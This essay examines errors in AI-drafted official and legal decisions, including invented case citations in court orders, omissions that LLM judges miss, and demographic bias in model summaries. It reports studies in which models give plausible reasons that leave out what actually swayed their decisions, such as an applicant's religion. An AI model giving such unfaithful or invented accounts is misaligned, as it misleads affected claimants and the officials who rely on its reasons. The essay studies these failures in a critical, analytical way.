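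The route to a correction probably explains more. In both American federal cases, lawyers already appearing before the judge could write to the judge directly, and the judge could withdraw the order the next day. Shahid, Neill-Fraser and the man in Canada had to bring their cases before another court. Litigation took up most of the months they waited, and the false statement stayed in force during that time.

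Most of these people also had professional help. A partner at a large firm caught the CorMedix errors, a human rights organisation represented Neill-Fraser, and a law firm partner represented the refugee. Nobody known to have been acting alone exposed any of the six errors. Unrepresented people may find false citations too, but cases with lawyers are more likely to reach a court whose rulings journalists read. Still, the pattern fits the position of the woman with the refusal letter, who has no particular reason to look up the ruling.

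A false citation can stand indefinitely if no one checks it. Neill-Fraser's parole runs until 2032, and the conditions might have lasted as long if she had accepted them. The Tasmanian government has since asked the consultancy KordaMentha to review the board. Carolino (2026) reports in *Tasmania Parole Board to undergo independent review of governance* that the reviewers are to look into any instances in which someone put unreliable AI-generated material before the board. One complaint has thus led to an inspection that could cover parolees who never complained, but the government ordered it only after a case that had attracted national attention.

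### Was AI the cause?

Only the two American federal judges have confirmed that AI was involved, and they did so three months later, when a senator asked. The lawyers who reported the errors had not mentioned AI. Wingate at first attributed the problems to "clerical errors" and refused to explain further, according to ABA Journal's *Who—or what—is to blame for 2 federal judges' error-filled withdrawn opinions?*.

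Both judges gave their explanations in letters to the head of the federal courts' administrative office, to be forwarded to Senator Charles Grassley. Neals (2025) wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research, against the rules of both the judge's chambers and the law school. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order from public documents in the case. Both said, in nearly identical words, that an early draft had gone onto the public docket by mistake, before the usual review and citation checks.

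If that is right, the errors got through because nobody ran the internal checks, and the parties' lawyers were the first people to check the drafts properly. Neals has since issued a written version of his chambers' ban on generative AI. Wingate now requires a second clerk to review every draft and staff to attach a printout of each cited case. The printouts should stop invented cases, and false quotations too if someone reads them, but they would not have exposed the four declarations by people who had nothing to do with the Mississippi lawsuit. To catch an error like that, the second clerk has to check the draft against the case file.

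The Administrative Office of the US Courts (2025) advised all federal judges and staff on 31 July, just after both withdrawals, to verify AI output independently. Both judges kept the faulty versions off the public docket so that no one would rely on them. This is sensible, but it makes the errors harder for outsiders to study. Wingate's original order is still public only because someone attached it to a later motion.

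The evidence of AI use in the other four cases is weaker. Snyman inferred AI use from the non-existent judgment. Neill-Fraser's lawyers described the false authorities as likely AI "hallucinations", the usual word for false statements that a language model presents as fact. In Georgia, Watkins made no finding about who or what had put the fictitious cases into the order, and could "only speculate" that AI had written the lawyer's brief. Watkins noted that the share of bogus citations in the brief, 73 percent, was consistent with a study in which general-purpose models answered falsely at least 75 percent of the time when asked about a court's core ruling. This is weak support, because the study tested models from around 2023, such as ChatGPT 3.5, and a careless or dishonest person could also produce a brief with 11 bad citations out of 15.

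Shira Scheindlin, a former federal judge, was "almost certain" that AI was used in the two American opinions, because she had never heard of a judge or clerk making up a case name or quotation. She was right, but the Canadian case suggests that the same inference is not always safe. Peter Ivanyi, the man's own lawyer, does not believe that AI was involved, and thinks the board member misunderstood a large amount of case law supplied by the government. The board tells its members not to use AI in their decisions. Inventing a case with a name, a year and a number is a much less ordinary human mistake than putting a garbled paraphrase in quotation marks.

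Occasionally someone pastes part of the exchange with the model into a decision letter. A refusal might end with an offer to make the tone warmer, for example. This would be good evidence that a model wrote the letter and that nobody read it to the end, but the findings could still be correct, and a letter without such text could be wrong throughout. Readers who find a line like this have a reason to check the letter, but they still have to look up each citation.

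### Wrong figures and Robodebt

None of the six decisions depended on a wrong figure. That may be because the person best placed to notice a false income or date is the one it describes, who seldom has a law firm or a journalist checking the decision too. Proof of a wrong figure is also more easily lost than proof about a cited court case. A legal database will still hold last decade's judgments, but a payslip from a café that closed five years ago may no longer exist.

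The problem is much worse when an office doesn't show how it calculated a figure, as in Australia's Robodebt scheme. Between 2015 and 2019, the government used ordinary automation, with no language model, to claim back welfare payments from people it believed it had overpaid. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office's records gave annual earnings. If those records did not match the earnings the person had reported, and the person supplied no further information, the system spread the annual income evenly across the fortnights and calculated a debt from the average.

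Suppose a man earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, lost his job, and claimed benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. His annual income was $26,000. Spread over 26 fortnights, that is $1,000 each, so he appears to have hidden $1,000 in every fortnight on benefits. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $150 (a simplified, invented rule), the calculation produces a debt of

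13 × 0.5 × ($1,000 − $150) = $5,525.

He owes nothing, although his annual income, his fortnightly reports and the arithmetic are all correct. The error is the assumption that he earned the same amount all year.

A man in this position could check every number he was shown and find no mistake. Early letters asked people to confirm or update their annual income but did not make clear that the system would average it, so someone who confirmed a correct total could help to create a false debt. To refute the debt, he had to discover the averaging and then produce payslips or bank statements for the fortnights in question, sometimes from years before. If he did nothing, the average stood, as if his silence supported the government's figure. Many people were silent because they could not reconstruct that figure.

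A list of the 26 fortnights, with assumed income beside reported income, would have made the error far easier to see. The man would have found $1,000 of earnings in a fortnight when he had no job. He would still have needed evidence, but he would have known what to dispute. The same remedy would work for a figure in an AI-drafted decision if the office kept the calculation that produced it. Asking a language model afterwards how it reached a number is a poor substitute, because the model may give a plausible calculation it did not use.

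Some people got the error recognised. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that averaging alone could not establish a debt. The government did not appeal, and it kept using the method. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so others with the same kind of debt could not easily find and rely on the ruling. The government conceded the point only in November 2019, in a Federal Court case that Deanna Amato brought with the help of a legal aid organisation. By then, according to the judge who approved a later class-action settlement, it had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

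## Omitted facts, authorities and alternatives

When a decision leaves something out, its recipient has no statement to dispute, unlike the recipient of a Robodebt letter, which at least named a debt. The decision may omit a fact from the record, a controlling authority (a statute or ruling that the decision-maker must follow), or an option that the decision-maker could have chosen. Who could notice the omission depends on which of these is missing.

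People usually know the facts they supplied or witnessed. The woman with the back injury, for example, knows what she told the caseworker. Anyone else can find these facts by reading the record, which has a fixed number of pages.

A controlling authority is often missing from the record. Suppose that, in an invented case, a higher tribunal has ruled that officials must consider pain when deciding how far someone can walk. Nothing in the woman's papers or memory would lead her to the ruling. A welfare adviser would probably know of it, and the department certainly should, since it lost the case. If the tribunal never published the ruling, few people outside the department may know of it. Similarly, in Robodebt, the tribunal did not publish Terry Carney's 2017 decision against averaging.

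Omitted options vary more in how easy they are to find. The half award is in the regulations, so anyone who reads them can find it. Other options aren't in any document. For example, the caseworker might have asked the consultant one more question, or postponed the decision until after an operation. An experienced colleague would think of these, but the woman might wish for them without knowing that the department could do them.

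A two-page letter has to leave out most of a forty-page file, and most of what it leaves out doesn't matter. An omission is an error only if the decision-maker should have considered the missing item, so finding these errors requires judging what is important as well as searching for what is missing.

### Does finding an omission mean redoing the work?

Williams argues that omissions are hard to detect because nothing in a draft points to what is missing. One example comes from a New York judge, who named "jurisdictional slippage" as a major problem with AI-generated filings. Such filings may ignore controlling rulings of the state's Appellate Division. If every case they do cite exists and supports the point it is cited for, a clerk who looks up each citation will find nothing wrong.

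An institution that adopted a language model to save reading time loses that saving if the caseworker has to read all forty pages to check a one-page summary.

Readers can sometimes detect an omission from the decision itself. A refusal might state that the assessor's findings outweigh "the consultant's opinion" without describing that opinion, and a careful reader would notice that something was missing. Readers who know what a type of document usually contains can also notice when a standard part is absent, such as the deadline for appeal in a refusal.

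Some checks don't require repeating the whole job. The woman can rely on her memory of the interview, and an official can compare the decision letter with the post room's log and see within a few minutes that it omits the consultant's letter, without weighing the medical evidence again. But this comparison would miss a summary that mentions the consultant's letter and reports only its least important sentence.

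Williams contrasts generated text with technology-assisted review, in which software picks out the documents relevant to a lawsuit. Lawyers can estimate how many relevant documents the software missed because the collection is fixed and people can label a sample of it by hand. Williams thinks this method does not carry over to generated documents, each of which is a one-off. That seems too pessimistic for facts in the record, because a case file is also a fixed collection. A department could pick files at random, list the important facts in each, and count how often the summaries include them. The collection of controlling law is much larger and keeps changing, and there may be no collection of options to sample.

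### How people judge an incomplete list

People who are not looking for a gap may not notice one. The classic evidence comes from *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978). A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways a system can fail into branches. One tree in the paper covered the reasons a car might not start, such as trouble with the battery or the fuel system, and ended with a branch for all other problems.

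Fischhoff and colleagues removed whole branches from the tree for some participants and asked them how often each remaining branch would be the cause. Ignition faults, for example, are just as common when their branch is removed, so their share should move to "all other problems". Participants moved far too little of that share, and the researchers concluded that people were "quite insensitive" to what the tree left out.

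A refusal letter that gives four reasons and two possible outcomes resembles a pruned tree. The reader judges the reasons and outcomes on the page, and the letter feels complete. The comparison is loose, because a claimant has a stake in the answer and knows some of the facts personally. She may be better than the participants at noticing that her own evidence is missing. She is probably worse than they were at noticing that the half award is missing, since most adults know more about why cars don't start than about benefit regulations.

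### Language models are poor at seeing gaps

An institution might ask a second language model to check the first one's draft, and a claimant without an adviser might paste her decision letter into a chatbot. Whether either check would help depends on how well models notice omissions.

In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked them to list the missing lines. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers, and proposed changes to software. They scored the answers using F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a model misses a removed line or lists one that is still there. The best model averaged 71.2. The top score on number sequences was 96, but no model scored more than 40 on the software changes.

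Fu and colleagues then reversed the test for three of the models by inserting lines from a Harry Potter dataset into the poems and software changes and asking the models to find them. The models scored about 99.5 on the poems and at least 86.2 on the software changes. Their scores were 56.9 points lower on average when they had to find removed lines. Oddly, models tended to do worse when fewer lines were missing.

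Fu and colleagues suggest an explanation based on attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each piece of a text to the others. A model can attend to an inserted line but not to a gap. When they put a marker wherever they had removed a line, performance improved by an average of 35.7 percent, though someone checking a real summary would have no such markers. The improvement fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because a marker also shows the model where to look, which would help whatever the cause.

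The models tested in AbsenceBench date from early 2025, and current ones would very likely score higher. An ordinary file-comparison program would have found every missing line. But such a program would not help check a summary, because a summary rewords its source and is supposed to leave most of it out.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied this harder task in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. They work at Composo, which builds tools for evaluating AI. They looked at medical notes that a model drafts from a recording of a consultation and a doctor then signs. They cite three audits of such notes in which omissions made up 54 to 86 percent of errors.

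The usual automated check is an "LLM judge", a second language model that reads the transcript and the note and reports problems. To test such judges, Fox and colleagues prepared sound notes for transcripts of acted, simulated and scripted consultations. They then made copies of the notes with one planted error each, removing a fact in 293 copies and adding or altering one in 202.

Fox and colleagues measured how often a judge scored the flawed copy lower than the original, counting ties as half, so guessing would score 0.5. Eight versions of the judge scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. Four of the eight had explicit instructions to check for missing information. One of these four got the best score on omissions, with its results averaged over eight runs on each note.

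The task is even harder for a real reviewer, who has only one version of the note. The version with the best omission score flagged 8.3 percent of the notes with an omission and 6.5 percent of the complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Two versions that answered yes or no flagged more than 40 percent of the notes with omissions, but also about 32 percent of the complete ones.

These judges had to answer without reasoning first. When Fox and colleagues let one of them reason at length, its score on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.67. Its score on added and altered content rose as well, so the gap remained. A judge from Google's Gemini family did better on both, scoring 0.68 on omissions and 0.96 on added or altered content.

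Legal material shows the same pattern. *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a benchmark from Seoul National University and the company KT, asks models to judge whether statements about real Korean court decisions, such as summaries or lists of relevant precedents, are correct. Some statements contain invented material, and others omit something legally essential. The strongest of the 13 models overall, gpt-5.4, scored 0.933 out of 1 on the invented material and 0.533 on the omissions, which is not much better than guessing. The models did worst on lists with relevant precedents missing, averaging 0.293. They had to answer almost immediately, so the scores may understate what a model can do with time to reason.

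One item concerned a mortgage contract that the Supreme Court of Korea had held void because a party lacked the mental capacity to make it. A model accepted a summary that stated this conclusion correctly but left out the evidence about capacity and the Court's response to the lower court. Someone who read only the summary would not learn the basis for the conclusion and would have little reason to suspect that anything was missing.

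### Physicians missed both kinds of error

An experiment with physicians did not find that they caught omissions less often than other errors. A lower rate would be expected if omissions were especially hard for people to notice too.

*Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Patient Portal Messaging in Primary Care* (Biro, Handley and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 20 primary care physicians around Baltimore and Washington each reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages and could edit them before "sending". Four drafts contained serious errors, described in Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. One misspelt a medicine's name, and another gave outdated advice on Covid-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave generic advice about stomach viruses when a child's symptoms pointed to diabetic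 ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that each error was missed by at least 13 of the 20 physicians, and that physicians missed two-thirds of the flawed drafts on average. Only one physician addressed the errors in all four. Five caught the missing warning about ketoacidosis. According to Fox and colleagues' summary of the results, physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors, roughly a quarter to a third of the time.

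With only four errors and 20 physicians, the experiment could easily have failed to detect a moderate difference between the two kinds of error, and different errors might have produced one. It is still good evidence against the view that omissions are always much harder for people to find. The physicians missed most errors of both kinds, whereas the language models in the tests above easily found added content but missed omissions.

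A likely reason is that the physicians already knew what a good reply should contain. A physician who reads the child's symptoms can think of ketoacidosis before looking at the draft, and will then notice the missing warning as easily as the misspelt medicine. The main obstacle may have been inattention. Medical Economics reports that between 35 and 45 percent of the physicians sent each flawed draft unedited, and that 90 percent said they trusted the AI's performance. Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have become less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine.

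The child's parent knows the symptoms better than the physician does, but wrote to the clinic because they did not know what the symptoms meant. A reply about stomach viruses would look like an answer to them. A patient who received the misspelt medicine could compare the name with the label on the box. The two kinds of error are therefore not equally visible to the people who receive the replies, although they were about equally visible to physicians.

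Likewise, an experienced caseworker who knows the regulations and has the file open can form an idea of what the refusal letter should contain, and so has a fair chance of noticing that it omits the half award or the consultant's letter. The woman can notice only the omission of things she already knows about. Williams's argument therefore holds for readers with no independent idea of what belongs in the decision, and most affected people are in that position regarding law and options. The argument is too strong for trained reviewers, who may instead miss omissions because they don't look closely enough.

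Reviewers probably catch more omissions when they have the source at hand. In Biro's experiment, which Fox and colleagues class as review without the source document, physicians had the patient's message but no document stating the diagnosis that the draft had missed. Fox and colleagues also cite a study in which clinicians who read with the source alongside found 50.4 percent of omissions, though Fox and colleagues consider that figure optimistic. The tasks differ too much to credit the whole improvement to the source. If clinicians with the source open miss about half of omissions, a caseworker's signature is weak evidence that nothing important is missing.

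Being present at the original conversation may also help people detect omissions. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), physicians at a Californian health system checked AI-drafted notes of their own patient visits, usually on the same day. They reported omissions more often than any other error, finding them in 18 percent of 356 notes, compared with invented information in 11.5 percent. Most of the omissions were minor, but one note left out a CT scan that the physician had discussed.

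Nobody compared these notes with recordings, so the number of omissions the physicians overlooked is unknown. The survey also asked them directly whether the draft left out anything they would have included, a question most readers of a finished document don't ask themselves. A benefits department could copy both features by showing the claimant the interview summary within a day and asking what it leaves out. Although she would lack a physician's sense of what matters, she would remember what she said.

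### Listing the facts and checking each one

The LLM judges did badly when they faced the open question of whether anything was missing. Fox and colleagues got better results by breaking it into many closed questions. Their method has four steps:

1. A model reads the transcript, without seeing the note, and lists the medically important facts, about 39 per consultation.
2. Another model removes unsupported and duplicate facts from the list and grades the rest by importance.
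3. For each remaining fact, a model decides whether the note contains it fully, partly or not at all. Another check follows for facts that seem to be absent.
4. The system flags the note if any fact graded "critical" is absent.

This is the kind of completeness test auditors use. For the refusal letter, the list might include the consultant's finding that the woman cannot sit for more than twenty minutes. The model would then search the letter for that finding.

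The closed questions matter more than the list. When Fox and colleagues gave an ordinary judge the list but still asked for one overall score, they got only about a third of the improvement. Averaging the separate answers also works poorly, because one missing fact among 38 barely changes the average. Complete notes contained 95.3 percent of the listed facts on average, and notes with an omission contained 92.9 percent. A rule triggered by a single missing critical fact avoids this problem.

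On the full test set, the four-step method flagged 24.6 percent of the notes with an omission and 2.7 percent of the complete notes. Fox and colleagues also tested a single long prompt, written by an automated optimiser, that instructs one model to list the facts and check each of them. When allowed to reason, the model flagged 36.9 percent of the notes with an omission and 6.2 percent of the complete ones. The detection rate for critical omissions was 39.7 percent with the four-step method and 58.9 percent with the single prompt.

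Suppose that 100 of an office's 1,000 letters omit something important and that these rates carry over unchanged. The four-step method would flag about 25 of the 100 flawed letters and 24 of the 900 complete ones. About half of its flags would be right, but 75 flawed letters would go out unflagged. The single prompt would flag about 37 flawed letters and 56 complete ones.

The four-step method names the missing fact, so a caseworker can check a flag in a minute or two, while the single prompt gives only a score and the caseworker has to look for the gap. The single prompt costs about 5 cents a note, and the four-step method costs 45 cents. Both repeat part of the original work, as Williams argues any check for omissions must, but a model does this so cheaply that cost is no longer much of an objection. The larger problem is that both methods still miss most omissions.

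Neither method is good at detecting omissions of facts that the note normally states twice. A medical note may record an examination finding under "Examination" and mention it again under "Assessment". If the first mention is missing, a model looking for the fact anywhere in the note finds the second and marks the fact as present. Of 57 notes with this kind of omission, the four-step method flagged none and the single prompt flagged four, about as many as its false-alarm rate would produce.

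An omission can matter even when the fact still appears elsewhere in the note. Fox and colleagues accept that these omissions lose the least information, but in 55 of the 61 such pairs they built, the surviving mention was under a different heading. A doctor who looked only at the examination section would miss it.

The same weakness could be more serious in an official decision. Many refusals list the evidence the department received. If the woman's letter lists the consultant's report but never mentions it again, a search for the report will find it even though the reasoning doesn't address it. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately, but they have not tried this. For a refusal, that would mean searching only the reasons.

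Grading importance is also unreliable without written criteria. Two AI models grading the same medical details without them agreed hardly more often than by chance, but agreement improved a lot with a rubric. The threshold matters too. When Fox and colleagues extended the four-step rule to facts of middling importance, it flagged 59 percent of the notes with an omission, but also 35.7 percent of the complete ones. A benefits office would need criteria based on the legal test, so that the number of days on which the woman can walk to the shop counts as critical and the name of the shop does not.

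The rates also changed when Fox and colleagues moved from planted errors to 261 notes written by three commercial products. The four-step method flagged 51.7 percent of the notes with a confirmed omission, but also 22.4 percent of those in which reviewers had confirmed no error. The single prompt flagged 85.1 and 44.2 percent, respectively. Some of these false alarms may have been real omissions that the reviewers missed, since real notes leave out more than the test notes did. An office that adopted either method would have to set its thresholds using its own letters. If it used the four-step method, it would also need a separate check for false statements, which that method is poor at finding.

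None of these experiments involved benefit files or court records, which can be far longer and less orderly than a consultation. A claimant who has her file can also compare it with the reasons without AI, and any item the reasons do not discuss is a specific point she can raise in her appeal.

An office could check for omitted authorities in a similar way, but it would need a list from outside the case file. For a benefit with thousands of similar claims, specialists could maintain a list of the leading rulings on each condition, and the office could check every draft against it. In an unusual case, someone would have to research the law first. Models scored poorly on missing precedents in *TriBench-Ko*, which suggests that a quick answer from a model can't replace this research.

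### Options that no document lists

Where the rules fix the possible outcomes, checking for a missing option is easier than checking for a missing fact. If the regulations allow a full award, a half award or none, a clerk or a simple program can confirm that the letter deals with all three. Checking for missing facts means listing the facts in a long transcript and grading them by importance.

The method fails for options that nobody has written down, such as waiting for the operation, because someone has to think of an option before anyone can check whether the letter considers it. Fox and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which AI models reviewed answer lists with planted mistakes. The models caught wrongly inserted items six to seven times as often as missing ones. Chen and colleagues argue that a reviewer can question only the candidates it can name, and so must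 draw up the list itself to confirm that it is complete.

A department could use a model to suggest options for each case before the caseworker decides. Some suggestions would be useful, and others unlawful or pointless. But no one could calculate the system's detection rate, because there is no agreed list of the options it should have found. If the same model also drafted the letter, it might well miss the same option in both tasks.

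A legal duty to state the options considered would give affected people more information for spotting omissions. It would help most if officials had to fill in a form on which someone other than the drafter had set fixed headings, including one for the half award.

The duty would be less useful if officials chose which options to list. Participants in the fault-tree experiment treated a pruned tree as if it were nearly complete, and a letter that rejects three options may also discourage the reader from thinking of a fourth. No experiment has tested this with official letters, but the possibility is a reason to prefer fixed headings and to ask an open question at the interview about what else the department could do.

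A language model can fill every heading on the form with a plausible sentence, whether or not the caseworker considered the option. "A half award is not appropriate because your condition does not limit you sufficiently" would fit thousands of refusals, so the woman cannot tell from it whether the caseworker considered a half award. She is still better off with that sentence than without it, because she now knows about the half award and can dispute the reason for refusing it.

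## Evidence given too much or too little weight

A decision can include all the evidence and still give some of it too much or too little weight. Readers of the decision cannot see the weight of a piece of evidence, which is how much it affects the outcome.

In the benefit case, three years of treatment records support the claim and a ten-minute telephone assessment goes against it. Suppose the records count for +3, the assessment counts for −2, and the claim succeeds if the total is above zero:

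3 − 2 = +1

The woman gets the benefit. Now suppose the model that drafts the decision gives the records half the weight they deserve:

(0.5 × 3) − 2 = −0.5

The claim fails. It would have succeeded with any weight above two-thirds on the records, so a smaller misjudgment would not have changed the outcome. Every decision on conflicting evidence involves a similar balance, though officials don't add up scores like this.

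The award letter and the refusal letter can both truthfully say that the department considered all the evidence, and both can list the records and the assessment and describe them accurately. If the woman checks the refusal against her file, she will find nothing missing.

She can't learn much from the outcome either, because reasonable people weigh evidence differently. One experienced tribunal member might discount the records by a quarter because some of them are old, and still award the benefit, at +0.25. Another might discount them by half and refuse. Both views could be defensible, but she can't tell whether the department's view was, because the letter doesn't state any weights.

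Each claimant sees only one letter, but the weight given to evidence would be easier to judge by comparing many cases. If a department refused nearly everyone who had long treatment records and one bad telephone call, it would be fairly clear that the call was deciding the claims.

### One case at a time

In 1986, the psychologist Faye Crosby and colleagues found that people detected pay discrimination more easily in combined data than case by case. In *Women acknowledge presence of workplace discrimination; rarely believe it applies to them*, Gilbert describes the design that Crosby's group used in several studies. Students read about an invented company that discriminated against women in all ten of its departments. Half of them saw the sex, performance and salary data in one large table, and the other half saw it one department at a time. The students who saw the single table were much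 more likely to spot the discrimination.

Lower pay for women in one department can have an innocent explanation. If chance alone decided which sex each department underpaid, women would be underpaid in all ten departments at only one in 1,024 companies. Someone who reviews the departments one at a time can accept an innocent explanation for each and never consider how unlikely the overall pattern is.

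Crosby also surveyed 182 men and 163 women with comparable jobs and training. The women earned significantly less on average, and most of them considered sex discrimination a serious social problem, but only 13 thought that they and all other women were being shortchanged. Some of the others may have been right about their own pay, since an average gap doesn't show which individuals are underpaid. For the same reason, a claimant can't infer from a department's bad record that the department was wrong to refuse her claim.

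*Organization of Information and the Detection of Gender Discrimination*, another experiment with ten departments, found that participants readily noticed when the better-qualified sex earned less within a department. They had more trouble noticing unfairness when it earned more, but not by as much as its qualifications deserved. Likewise, the woman would notice if a neighbour with a plainly milder injury got the benefit, but she would learn little if the neighbour's injury were slightly worse than hers.

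The participants in these experiments judged salaries at imaginary companies and had none of their own money at stake. A refused claimant has more reason to look for unfairness, but she has even less data than the students who saw one department at a time. In *A framing effect in the judgment of discrimination*, Hsee and Li (2022) found that people judging discrimination overlook information they could infer but are not shown, and a refusal letter does not mention the people who received awards.

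### Care records with the gender swapped

When someone compares claimants, a department can always reply that their cases were different. A paired test avoids this objection by giving a system two versions of the same case that differ in one detail.

Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, used paired tests on social workers' descriptions of the needs of 617 older people in London. Rickman used a language model to swap the gender in a copy of each description, so that "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith", and excluded any description that would not make sense after the change, such as one mentioning a mastectomy. Four models then summarised both versions at six length settings, producing 29,616 summaries. Two of the models, Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, were from 2024, and the other two were from 2019 and served as benchmarks.

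Llama 3's summaries showed no significant gender difference on any measure. Gemma's summaries contained nearly 5 percent more terms about physical health for men than for women (15,065 compared with 14,391) and about 8 percent more terms about mental health. They used the word "complex" 167 times for men and 105 times for women, often to describe a medical history. From one set of notes, Gemma's summaries described a man with a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility, and a woman who was independent "despite her limitations".

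Some of these differences are omissions. In one pair, the man's summary listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's mentioned only "health complications". A reader with the notes could find the missing diagnoses. Other differences are of emphasis. One summary described a woman with dementia as needing assistance with daily activities, which neither she nor her family would be likely to dispute. That description looks weak only when compared with the summary of the same notes about a man, which described him as unable to meet his needs at home.

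A search for false statements would have found almost nothing. Rickman looked for diagnoses the models had invented and found 18 across all the summaries.

Care managers allocate services according to need, so Rickman worries that women could receive less help as a result. The study did not test this, and a care manager might correct a misleading summary after meeting the person. Gemma and Llama 3 were small models and are now more than two years old, and the descriptions were no longer than 500 words.

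Tests of newer models mostly find small effects or none. *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 705 dental X-rays. All three changed some recommendations when the request included the patient's race or sex, but the largest average shift was less than 6 percent of one step on the rating scale. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage in which only the applicant's name varied. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a reliable difference.

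The instructions given to a model can matter as much as the model itself. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* reports ten significant differences in accuracy between demographic groups when models received basic instructions, and none when they were told to reason step by step. A department therefore can't rely on a published test of the model it uses, because its own instructions may produce different results.

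Writing style, like race and sex, can receive weight it doesn't deserve. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) had two language models rewrite American consumers' complaints about financial companies in 36 styles, suggesting writers of different ages, places, education and social class. Priest told the models to preserve every fact. Three AI systems, including GPT-5-mini, then decided whether each complainant should receive money, some other remedy or nothing.

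On 1,000 complaints that Priest had held back for the final test, the chance of receiving money differed by at most 0.5 percentage points between groups. But two versions of the same complaint led to different decisions about money 2.6 to 6.3 percent of the time. Some rewrites changed a fact that mattered, but decisions still differed among rewrites where two independent AI checkers found no such change. All three systems responded far more strongly to relevant facts than to style.

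Most of the variation that Priest analysed came from incidental wording, the order of the options and random noise, and very little came from the type of person the style suggested. Someone who loses money because of an unlucky phrase may have nothing in common with others who do. Even a large table like the one Crosby's students saw would not reveal the problem if it grouped people by age or education, because these decisions would be spread across every group.

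### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Paired tests would be less necessary if the reasons in a letter revealed how the model had weighed the evidence. Researchers distinguish a plausible explanation, which convinces the reader, from a faithful one, which accurately describes how the model reached its answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) takes this distinction from a 2020 paper by Jacovi and Goldberg, along with their view that faithfulness comes in degrees.

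*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) reports explanations that were plausible but not faithful. In one example, two loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one and approved the other. The reasoning for the rejection treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem, while the reasoning for the approval gave the same ratio less weight than the applicant's creditworthiness. Neither mentioned religion as a factor.

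This is the same kind of error as the halved weight in the benefit example, but it occurred in a real model. An applicant who received either explanation could check the debt figure, find it correct, and conclude that the decision was at least arguable.

Across 2,500 loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when the application gave a minority religion. It cited religion in only 12.4 percent of the responses where the decision changed. Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models on loans, hiring and university admissions, and found similar unstated effects of up to about 6 points. The gender and race effects favoured women and minority applicants. In the loan task, some models also favoured formal writing or better English, which could matter a great deal to people who write to a benefits office without help.

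In this study, "bias" means any systematic shift, whether or not it is unfair. Because the method looks for factors that models seldom mention, it does not show how often explanations are unfaithful overall. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned demographic details much more openly than the other models. The study does show that readers can't assume a factor had no influence just because the explanation leaves it out.

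Other evidence suggests that stated reasons sometimes matter. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) gave small open models a question and several possible answers, each with a short profile. After choosing, the model had to name an answer it had ruled out and what was missing from that answer's profile. Rastogi then added a sentence supplying the missing fact and asked the question again. If the stated reason was genuine, the model should have become more likely to switch to that answer.

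The added fact changed the choice significantly more than an irrelevant sentence of similar length did in only one of three versions of the experiment. About 32 percent of the specific reasons were false, because the profile already contained the supposedly missing fact.

If the woman's letter wrongly says that she supplied no evidence from a consultant, she can easily prove that she did. But Rastogi's results suggest that correcting a stated reason will not always change a model's answer, because the reason may have had little influence on it.

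Pasquale (2025), in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?*, worries about what happens to officials when reasons become this easy to produce. Nevada planned to use a Google AI service in unemployment benefit appeals. The system would read the hearing transcript and evidence, then recommend a ruling with its own analysis. A human referee would approve or revise it. The state hoped to cut the time per ruling from three hours to five minutes, which is enough to read a recommendation but hardly enough to weigh the hearing evidence again. Pasquale argues that in many cases a person should have to work out the reasons, in response to the claimant's arguments.

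One reply is that human officials also decide first and write the reasons afterwards, and that their reasons may leave out what swayed them. Human judges are open to irrelevant influences. In an experiment with 31 US federal judges, researchers varied how sympathetic the defendant was in a simulated war crimes appeal and whether the lower court had followed precedent. The defendant's attributes influenced the judges at the margins, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. Posner and Saran (2025) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o in *Judge AI* and found that precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, but sympathy for the defendant did not.

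*Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) reports that five models, including two versions of ChatGPT 5, were less influenced by prestige than people are but more prone to the "virtuous victim" effect, a tendency to think better of someone's character because that person has been wronged.

The reply is a good answer to anyone who compares AI-drafted reasons with those of a perfectly candid official. It is less reassuring about the overall risk, because one model may draft letters for an entire department. Some caseworkers overrate telephone assessments and others underrate them, but a model that overrates them does so in every region and every week, and the claimants it harms will all receive sensible-sounding reasons.

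### Why noticing is often not enough

If the woman does work out that the telephone call outweighed her treatment records, a tribunal that hears the case afresh can weigh the evidence itself. But many appeal bodies, and most courts reviewing a government decision, ask only whether the first decision-maker acted lawfully and reasonably. They are usually more willing to correct a misapplied legal test than a questionable weighing of the evidence.

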